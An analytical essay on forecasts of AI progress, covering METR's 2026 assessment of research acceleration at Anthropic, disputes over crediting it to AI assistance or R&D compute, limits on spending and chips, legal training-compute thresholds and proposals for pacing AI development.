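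The present uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4× in an internal survey in April 2026, which Lifland and colleagues suspect is too high.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20× | Date, at five months per doubling |
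|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2× | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2× | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4× | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. Answers from Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1× doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Constant exaggeration would not affect the growth rate much, but growing enthusiasm among employees would look like faster progress.

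Revenue, the other added measure, doesn't depend on test suites or employees' impressions. It reflects what customers will pay for, and the 2025 survey suggests that forecasters had not anticipated it from benchmark scores. But companies can raise revenue by finding new customers for models they already have, so revenue may not grow at the same rate as the ability to automate programming.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement gives some protection against a fault in any one measure, but much less against a change in the inputs. All three measures rose during the same years of rapid compute growth, and the group's full model uses each of them to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would require. In August the three forecasters' median dates ranged from November 2027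 to January 2030, assuming developers go as fast as technically feasible, and in November the group shortened its forecasts again.

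## Autumn 2026: the dispute over what is speeding up Anthropic's research

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Anthropic tracks this trend with the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines internal and public benchmarks. The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed its start. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, but the slope after the break depended almost entirely on Mythos.

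Anthropic credited the jump to human research. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that they had not had significant help from the AI models of the time, but it kept the details secret. Others suspected a larger training run. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the training compute of Grok 4. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend implied for spring 2026, so compute could explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had fallen below that trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was only about one point above the old trend in scores. This suggested that the jump came from something particular to Mythos rather than from faster research across the company.

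Anthropic also argued that AI assistance was not yet transforming its research. Its staff had reported an average uplift of 4×, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× would take an uplift about ten times larger. Greenblatt disputed this conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He used a simple formula:

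speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

All three quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI assistance, and labour counts how much faster the staff effectively work. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, so

overall speed = ⅔ × speed of software progress + ⅓

With R&D compute unchanged, an uplift of 4× makes software progress 2.15× as fast and overall progress about 1.75× as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3×. Anthropic thought it would take roughly 40×, which by this formula would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, but even at 0.3, a 40× uplift more than doubles the pace. He doubted the survey more than the formula. He guessed that AI made Anthropic's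 staff about 1.55× as fast, which would make overall progress about 1.2× as fast.

Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's reassurance that if AI did cause the jump, the cause was an earlier, weaker generation of models, not Mythos. Redwood Research points out that this should increase concern, because a stronger model would presumably speed up research even more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

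METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, when it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

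METR published its conclusions on 5 November without much of the evidence behind them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore cannot check METR's judgement, and even the full evidence might not have settled the matter for them.

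Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI.

| METR's analysis of the AECI | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5× to 2.8× |
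| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1×, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

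Anthropic's own view was closer to METR's than its publications had suggested. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the leading indicators in that version.

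### A faster trend or a late start

Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time gain.

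A mixture of a jump and a steeper slope remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63× as steep as before also matched the points well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump raises the level once, while a steeper slope adds to the gain every year. Three years of growth at 1.9× the old rate yields as much progress as 5.7 years at the old rate. At 1.63×, it yields as much as 4.9 years, plus whatever the jump added.

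The blogger nostalgebraist, an earlier critic of Cotra's biological anchors, accepts the steeper slope but suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger notes that the industry's leading ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI research assistants, since the coding agents of 2024 were too weak.

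Much of METR's account is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before then may exaggerate the change. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about 2026. If the slope has been roughly constant since the break, METR's view requires the other causes to have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, because the gains from a new training method eventually run down, but nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require such a coincidence. A slope that keeps getting steeper as the models improve would be a more decisive sign, but one year of scores is too short a record to show whether that is happening.

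### How AI got most of the credit

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR had good grounds for this, because Anthropic had shown it internal figures for training compute. Outsiders could only guess at these figures when Mythos appeared. METR was much less sure of the 80% figure, which it called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure, and some of the evidence METR used to weigh the possible causes is not public.

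In the published interviews, researchers gave different explanations for the speedup. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them 12× as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

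In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that an acceleration of this size would require an uplift of about 10× if AI caused it by speeding up researchers alone. Training compute grows no faster than before, so doubling the rate of overall progress means that software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so the uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or between 4× and 9×. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more and more labour. She notes that her result is surprisingly close to the 12× from the staff polls, but both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

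Other estimates of uplift are lower, though they measure different things. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under several standard economic models this increase implied an uplift above 2× from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

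The best-controlled comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), covers a single task. Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8× speedup. This is the gain from one model to the next, so the uplift over having no AI is probably larger on this task. But the study was a pilot, and its task had a clear numerical score, which is the kind of work models do best.

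### Tadepalli's division of the credit

METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but R&D compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that R&D compute probably accounts for a large part of what METR credited to AI. Researchers who can write and launch experiments faster need more chips to run them on, so a company whose researchers become twice as productive has a strong reason to expand its R&D compute.

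Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company multiplies R&D compute by the same factor, then

speed of software progress = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's figures attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.55 × 80%) and 36% to compute (0.45 × 80%). The other 20% has separate, unidentified causes.

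This also lowers the uplift needed to explain the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, an overall speed of 1.7× requires software to improve about twice as fast. To achieve that, AI has to make researchers 3.7× as fast if R&D compute stays on its old trend, but only about 2× as fast if compute grows in step with labour. An uplift of 2× is consistent with Kwa's estimate and does not depend on the staff polls, so Tadepalli's account is easier to reconcile with the more careful measurements.

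Some of the interviews also support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". It also notes that METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can obtain more compute, which would make compute a contributor to the acceleration.

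He infers from Anthropic's incentives that R&D compute must have risen above its previous trend, but he has no figures showing that it did. Growth at the previous rate, however fast, would not explain the speedup, because it already contributed to the earlier pace. For example, if R&D compute had been on course to triple in a year, his account would require it to have grown about sixfold.

Anthropic had more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about 10× a year, compared with 3× to 4× for OpenAI. But a company may not spend new revenue on compute, and it can use new chips to serve customers or train larger models instead of running experiments. Todd also describes 10× as Anthropic's longer-term rate, so it isn't by itself evidence that anything changed in late 2025. Data on how Anthropic divides its chips among these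 uses would help, and the company has begun to propose such disclosures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Rising costs and slow reallocation

The equal expansion of labour and compute depends on the price of compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a company that can buy any amount at a constant price, and values each unit of progress the same, does best by raising R&D compute in exact proportion to labour. If each additional chip costs more than the last, it stops earlier. Suppose the marginal cost of compute rises as the amount used to the power *ε*. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives

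R&D compute ∝ labour^(0.55 ÷ (0.55 + *ε*))

and labour's share of the joint gain becomes (0.55 + *ε*) ÷ (1 + *ε*). Constant prices mean *ε* = 0, and *ε* = 1 means that the marginal cost doubles whenever compute doubles.

| Marginal cost each time compute doubles | Extra compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 55% | 44% |
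| Rises 1.5× | 40% | 72% | 57% |
| Rises 2× | 28% | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5× | 23% | 81% | 64% |
| Rises 4× | 16% | 85% | 68% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's result that AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises about 2.5× with every doubling, which agrees with the third column. Since METR attributed only 80% of the acceleration to AI, the corresponding share of the whole is 64%.

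This makes his headline claim fragile. AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below half only if marginal cost rises by less than 15% with each doubling of compute. That condition is hard to meet, because chips were scarce and a company whose revenue is growing tenfold a year gives up a good deal of income when it moves chips from customers to experiments.

Tadepalli has a partial answer. The formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. If researchers achieve little without compute, as the interviews suggest, extra compute is worth buying even at a steep price. On his figures, AI's share of the joint gain then stays below 75% even when marginal cost rises fourfold per doubling, compared with 85% in the table. AI's share of the whole gain would be more than 44% but less than 60%, clearly below 80%.

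Anthropic may also have wanted more R&D compute than it could get quickly. If it made only half of the best adjustment, measured in logarithms, AI's share of the total speed-up would be 57%. The share would fall below half only if Anthropic made nearly three quarters of the adjustment. Tadepalli considers a long delay unlikely because he expects leading developers to reconsider how they allocate compute every month. But reconsidering allocations doesn't increase the supply of chips, and new data centres take longer than a month to build.

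His exponents matter about as much as his assumptions about prices. If compute grows at the same rate as labour, a labour exponent of 0.3 gives AI 24% of the acceleration and one of 0.7 gives it 56%, both within the range Greenblatt found somewhat plausible. Even an exponent of 0.9 gives AI only 72%. Tadepalli argues against such a high value by comparing costs. A company that spends efficiently should divide its budget in proportion to the exponents, so 0.9 would mean spending nine times as much on research staff as on R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than the compute. Taken literally, that comparison puts labour's exponent below 0.5 and AI's share below 40%, but it is weak evidence for an exact figure because salaries may understate what scarce researchers contribute.

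### Compute that AI made worth buying

If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could still reply that AI caused the expansion and should be credited with the full 80%, since without AI neither the faster research nor the additional experiments would have happened.

Both answers are correct, because they compare the actual pace with different alternatives. METR's 80% compares it with the pace if Anthropic had never used AI in research and had therefore not bought the extra compute. Tadepalli's 36% for compute compares it with the pace if Anthropic had used AI but kept R&D compute on its old trend. If the actual pace is 1.9× and the excess over 1 is divided in proportion to the shares, the pace would have been about 1.2× in the first case and nearly 1.6× in the second. The percentages conflict only if someone reads both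 as AI's independent contribution.

For a forecast, the second comparison is often more useful. If Anthropic can keep adding R&D compute as its researchers speed up, a forecaster can treat the two as a single effect of AI. But if chips, power or money become scarce, part of the speedup disappears even though the models are as helpful as before. A pace that depended on both compute and help from the models would look like an effect of AI alone until one of them stopped growing.

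The reply on METR's behalf also assumes that Anthropic bought the compute because of AI assistance. Anthropic might have expanded its experiments anyway because customers were paying it more, investors were offering capital or competitors were spending heavily. Compute bought for those reasons would be a separate cause of the speedup, and METR's 80% would be too high even on its own terms.

With an overall pace of 1.9×, AI alone would produce a speedup of about 1.7× if it accounts for 80% of the gain, and about 1.4× if it accounts for 44%. Dividing the gain on a logarithmic scale leaves the first figure at 1.7× and lowers the second to 1.3×. The lower figures are close to the speedup of 1.15× to 1.3× that Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

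The distinction also affects whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The case for this is weaker if R&D compute that the company bought in response to AI counts as a separate input.

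### From 1.7× to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converting METR's estimates into a 1.7× speedup from AI. The forecasts were for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

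They reached this conclusion with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
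| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that a software intelligence explosion occurs | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that reach 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates span about a year and a half, a fairly narrow range for such different calculations. But several methods use Anthropic's own data from the same short period, so they can share an error. The choice of starting point can also shift the fourth method's date by five months, from December 2027 if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate to July 2027 if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago and the whole speedup has happened since.

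The earliest date comes from the full model and depends on a filtering step that warrants some caution. The group kept its existing distributions for all the uncertain inputs, generated possible futures and retained those that matched METR's result. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the futures had reached 1.7× by November 2026. The filtered forecast therefore depends on combinations of inputs that the group had considered very unlikely three months earlier. In the median retained run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model was wrong in some other way, the filter would compensate by selecting extreme inputs.

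The group tried a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by 1.2× in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because growth from 1.2× to 1.7× in six months is slower than the runs typically showed when they only had to match November. That growth is still rapid, since the excess over 1 doubled 1.8 times, from 0.2 to 0.7. With Tadepalli's 1.4× for November instead, it would have doubled once.

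Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why their earlier model had made 1.7× so improbable. They considered different input values and changes to the model's structure, but the analysis was preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is just below the level of an Automated Coder. They also inferred that each additional ECI point must recently have been adding more uplift than before. If so, a model fitted to earlier data would have underestimated how much the latest systems helped with research.

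Tadepalli's argument suggests another possibility, that the group's earlier model was less mistaken than it seemed. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of that model, with labour and R&D compute as separate inputs. If the group's model did not let R&D compute rise in response to uplift, the right comparison for it is AI's direct effect, which is 1.3× or 1.4× on Tadepalli's assumptions, rather than 1.7×.

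Replacing 1.7× with 1.4× would affect the methods unequally. The filtered model uses the number directly, so its date of February 2027 would move later. The extrapolation of research taste relies on the recent pace of progress, whatever caused it, and would change only if that pace did not last. The trend in reported uplift, which points to mid-2028, and the trend in automated tasks, which points to late 2027, do not use METR's 80%.

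## Which changes of trend matter for safety planning

Forecasts that AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027 assume that money, chips and better software keep arriving at about the present pace. A break in one of these trends would move the date, and could also change how fast AI improves afterwards, how many developers can build dangerous models, and whether laws written for the old trend still work. The table covers four breaks: slower growth in spending, the change in software progress that may follow, a shift of computation from training runs to inference and experiments, and AI taking over research.

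| Break | Arrival dates | Speed of later progress | Number of capable developers | Policies that depend on the old trend | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth slows | Later, most of all for distant milestones | Slower at the frontier | More if only the largest reach a ceiling; fewer if financing dries up | Plans that assume only a few companies can afford leading models | Developers cut chip orders; rental prices fall |
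| Software progress slows with it | Much later | Not much faster than hardware | Few | Training thresholds, which would stay useful for longer | Runs of equal size stop improving from year to year |
| Software progress continues alone | Somewhat later | Moderate | Many | Training thresholds and chip controls, which would lose force | New models beat older ones trained with the same compute |
| Compute moves to inference and experiments | Earlier if experiments gain, later if customers do | Depends on the same split | Few who can train leading models, many who can use them | Rules that apply above a certain size of training run | Final training runs take a smaller share of compute |
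| AI takes over research | Earlier | Faster, and accelerating if returns to research are high enough | Few while leaders pull ahead; more if software leaks | Limits on training runs alone; reviews timed to model releases | Software improves faster although R&D compute does not |

### How long spending can grow

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. At 4×, Anthropic's spending would rise from nearly $40 billion a year to over $600 billion in two years. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company has chip contracts worth $800 billion, which it would spend in about two and a half years at that growth rate. The contracts make a sudden halt less likely, but the spending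 still needs funding.

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). This included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts. Some of the growth in spending therefore came from higher prices rather than more computation.

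If costs keep growing faster than revenue, investors have to cover more of them. Anthropic began the process of selling shares to the public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The fall in AI share prices that autumn makes raising money this way more expensive, because a company has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, but it does not show that spending has slowed. The third-quarter accounts end in September, too early to show how developers responded, and contracts signed before the fall keep chips arriving for a while afterwards. Orders and rental prices for chips are better early signs of a slowdown.

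Chip supply also limits how long an AI company's computing power can keep growing at its recent rate. By May 2026, capital spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year had built up a worldwide stock of computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and another of its analyses found that OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in each of the two previous years. But Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Part of OpenAI's growth therefore comes from taking a larger share of the supply, which cannot exceed 100%. If both rates continued, OpenAI would need half of the world's AI computing power around the end of 2028 and all of it about a year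 and a half later.

Suppose training compute has been growing 5× a year and software improving 3× a year, and developers then stop raising their budgets while hardware keeps improving 1.4× a year. A milestone that was two years away would now be 3.8 years away if software keeps improving at the same rate. If software slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model assumes, it would be 9.6 years away. Planners who see spending level off should therefore avoid announcing a single new date until they know how software progress has changed.

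The cause of a slowdown also affects how many developers stay near the frontier. A ceiling on budgets limits the largest spenders first. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could then keep increasing its compute 5× a year while the leader's grows 1.4×, and would catch up in 1.8 years. If investors withdraw instead, developers without profits or rich parent companies have to cut back first, and the field may shrink to a few firms.

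### Legal thresholds in training FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

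In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and imposes its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶. Grok 4 was trained with five times that many operations, which is fifty times the European threshold of 10²⁵.

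A compute threshold can serve two purposes, which require changing it in opposite directions. Regulators who want to cover only the leading models have to raise it about 5× a year to keep up with training compute, while those who want to cover every model above a certain level of capability have to lower it as fast as software improves. If software improves 3× a year, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 15 after one year and about 50,000 after four. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, and SB 53 provides for regular reviews of its definitions, but neither provision specifies which purpose the threshold should serve.

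### How fast a threshold erodes

If software improves 3× a year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP four years ago now needs 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If software improves 10× a year, it needs only 10²¹ FLOP. If hardware also improves 1.4× a year, a run that cost $100 million four years ago would now cost about $320,000 in the first case and $2,600 in the second. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could pay either sum.

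Both results assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The Transformer's advantage over older designs seems to have grown roughly as compute to the power 0.42, so small runs gained less from it. Suppose all the improvements of the past four years behaved this way and made a run of 10²⁵ FLOP 81 times as efficient. To match the old capability, a developer needs a run of *x* × 10²⁵ FLOP, where

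81 × *x*^1.42 = 1

The answer is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a 22-fold saving instead of an 81-fold one.

The threshold erodes even more slowly if some of the measured progress came from using an old invention at a growing scale. A small developer whose runs stay the same size doesn't benefit from that part, so when measured progress is 3× a year, the developer gets only about 1.5×.

| Compute needed after four years for a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP | Measured progress of 3× a year | Measured progress of 10× a year |
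|---|---|---|
| Equal savings at every scale | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |
| New methods that save less in small runs | 4.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Some of the progress came from scaling up an old method | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² |

The exponent is so uncertain that the lower rows show the direction of the correction better than its size. Distillation works in the opposite direction, but only while small developers have a stronger model to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A threshold therefore loses effectiveness fastest when frontier models are improving and widely available.

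### Computation outside the training run

A training compute threshold also becomes less informative when developers use more of their compute for inference. Longer reasoning or many copies working together can improve a model's results without another training run. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training did. None of that inference compute counts towards the model's legal threshold.

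The boundary between training and inference is unclear too. A chip that generates a model's attempts during reinforcement learning does the same work as one that generates answers for a customer. The AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards training compute, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. These rules settle some of the unclear cases, but they leave out the compute used by AI agents that write code and run experiments for the next model.

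Companies have shifted compute between R&D and inference in different directions. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Downing reports that in the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill still went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. These figures count both final training runs and experiments as R&D, so they may not show a large shift from one to the other.

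Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists worldwide growth of 4.6× in a year for the capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6× for compute capacity. A rule based on chip counts would miss much of the increase in agent capacity, and one based on training FLOP could miss all of it.

Regulators could set limits on a model's measured performance instead. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's record, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A limit on pretraining loss would account for better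 pretraining methods, which a FLOP threshold misses, but not for gains from reinforcement learning and inference.

### When research feeds on itself

If AI takes over research, the speed of later progress depends on how much additional software progress each increase in research effort brings. Economists' models express this with a parameter, *r*, the returns to research:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^*r*

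Epoch AI explains that *r* is 1 if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*) times as long as the one before, where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With *r* = 1.25, the value in Davidson's model, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress stays exponential. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

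Analysts estimate *r* from past data by dividing the logarithmic growth in software efficiency by the logarithmic growth in research effort, so faster software progress raises *r*. But if larger training runs produced some of that progress, crediting all of it to research makes *r* too high. For illustration, we can assume that research effort grows 2.4× a year, the rate Crox needed in his rerun of Davidson's model, and that growing training runs contribute nearly 2× a year to software progress.

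| Software progress | *r* if research caused all of it | *r* after removing the effect of larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10× a year | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Moving from 3× to 10× a year roughly doubles *r*, somewhat less than the several-fold increase Epoch AI expects. Allowing for training compute lowers *r* below 1 in the first row but not in the second. So *r* could be above or below 1, depending on two numbers that researchers have measured poorly.

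The need for experiments raises the threshold further. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed grows as labour to the power 0.55 if R&D compute stays fixed, so progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the compute needed for experiments, and higher if huge numbers of AI researchers ended up waiting for chips. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, now considers an explosion less likely, but he doesn't rule it out. Better practice environments for reinforcement learning might improve models without larger training runs. He gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

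### Limiting training or limiting research

Since the summer of 2026, researchers and AI company staff have proposed ways of "pacing" AI, or deliberately delaying when it reaches a given level of capability. A government could limit the size of training runs, the compute that developers use for research, or both. Which option is best depends on where progress comes from.

If training compute has been growing 5× a year and software improves 3× a year at every scale, freezing the size of training runs slows progress to about 41% of its old pace. If much of the software gain depends on larger runs, progress slows to about 16%. In the first case, developers also keep finding improvements during the freeze. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the accumulated improvements a "software overhang". After two years, a run of the old size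 would have nine times the effective compute. Progress could jump when the freeze ends, and others could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

A limit on R&D compute slows the discovery of those methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. The cap covers experiments, data generation, training runs and the internal AI agents that support this work. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for such work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

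Cutting R&D's share of compute from 64% to 15% reduces R&D compute about 4.3-fold. Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would slow to 52% of its former speed, or to between 36% and 65% across the exponents he finds plausible. But the cap limits only R&D's share of compute, and total compute keeps growing. If a company's compute grows 4× a year, its capped R&D compute returns to the old level after about a year, close to the delay Larsen and Dean estimate. A longer delay would require tightening the cap every year or limiting R&D compute in absolute terms.

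Tadepalli argues that his account of Anthropic's acceleration supports limiting R&D compute. If additional experiments produced much of the speedup that METR credits mainly to AI, taking away the chips used to run them would reverse part of it. If AI labour produced nearly all of the speedup, the limit would have less effect, though experiments would still need chips. In the illustration above, a freeze on R&D compute also prevents runaway growth when software progress is 3× a year and *r* is 1.25, because the bar rises to 1.8. At 10× a year, *r* is above the bar even after the correction for training compute, so a freeze might only delay the acceleration.

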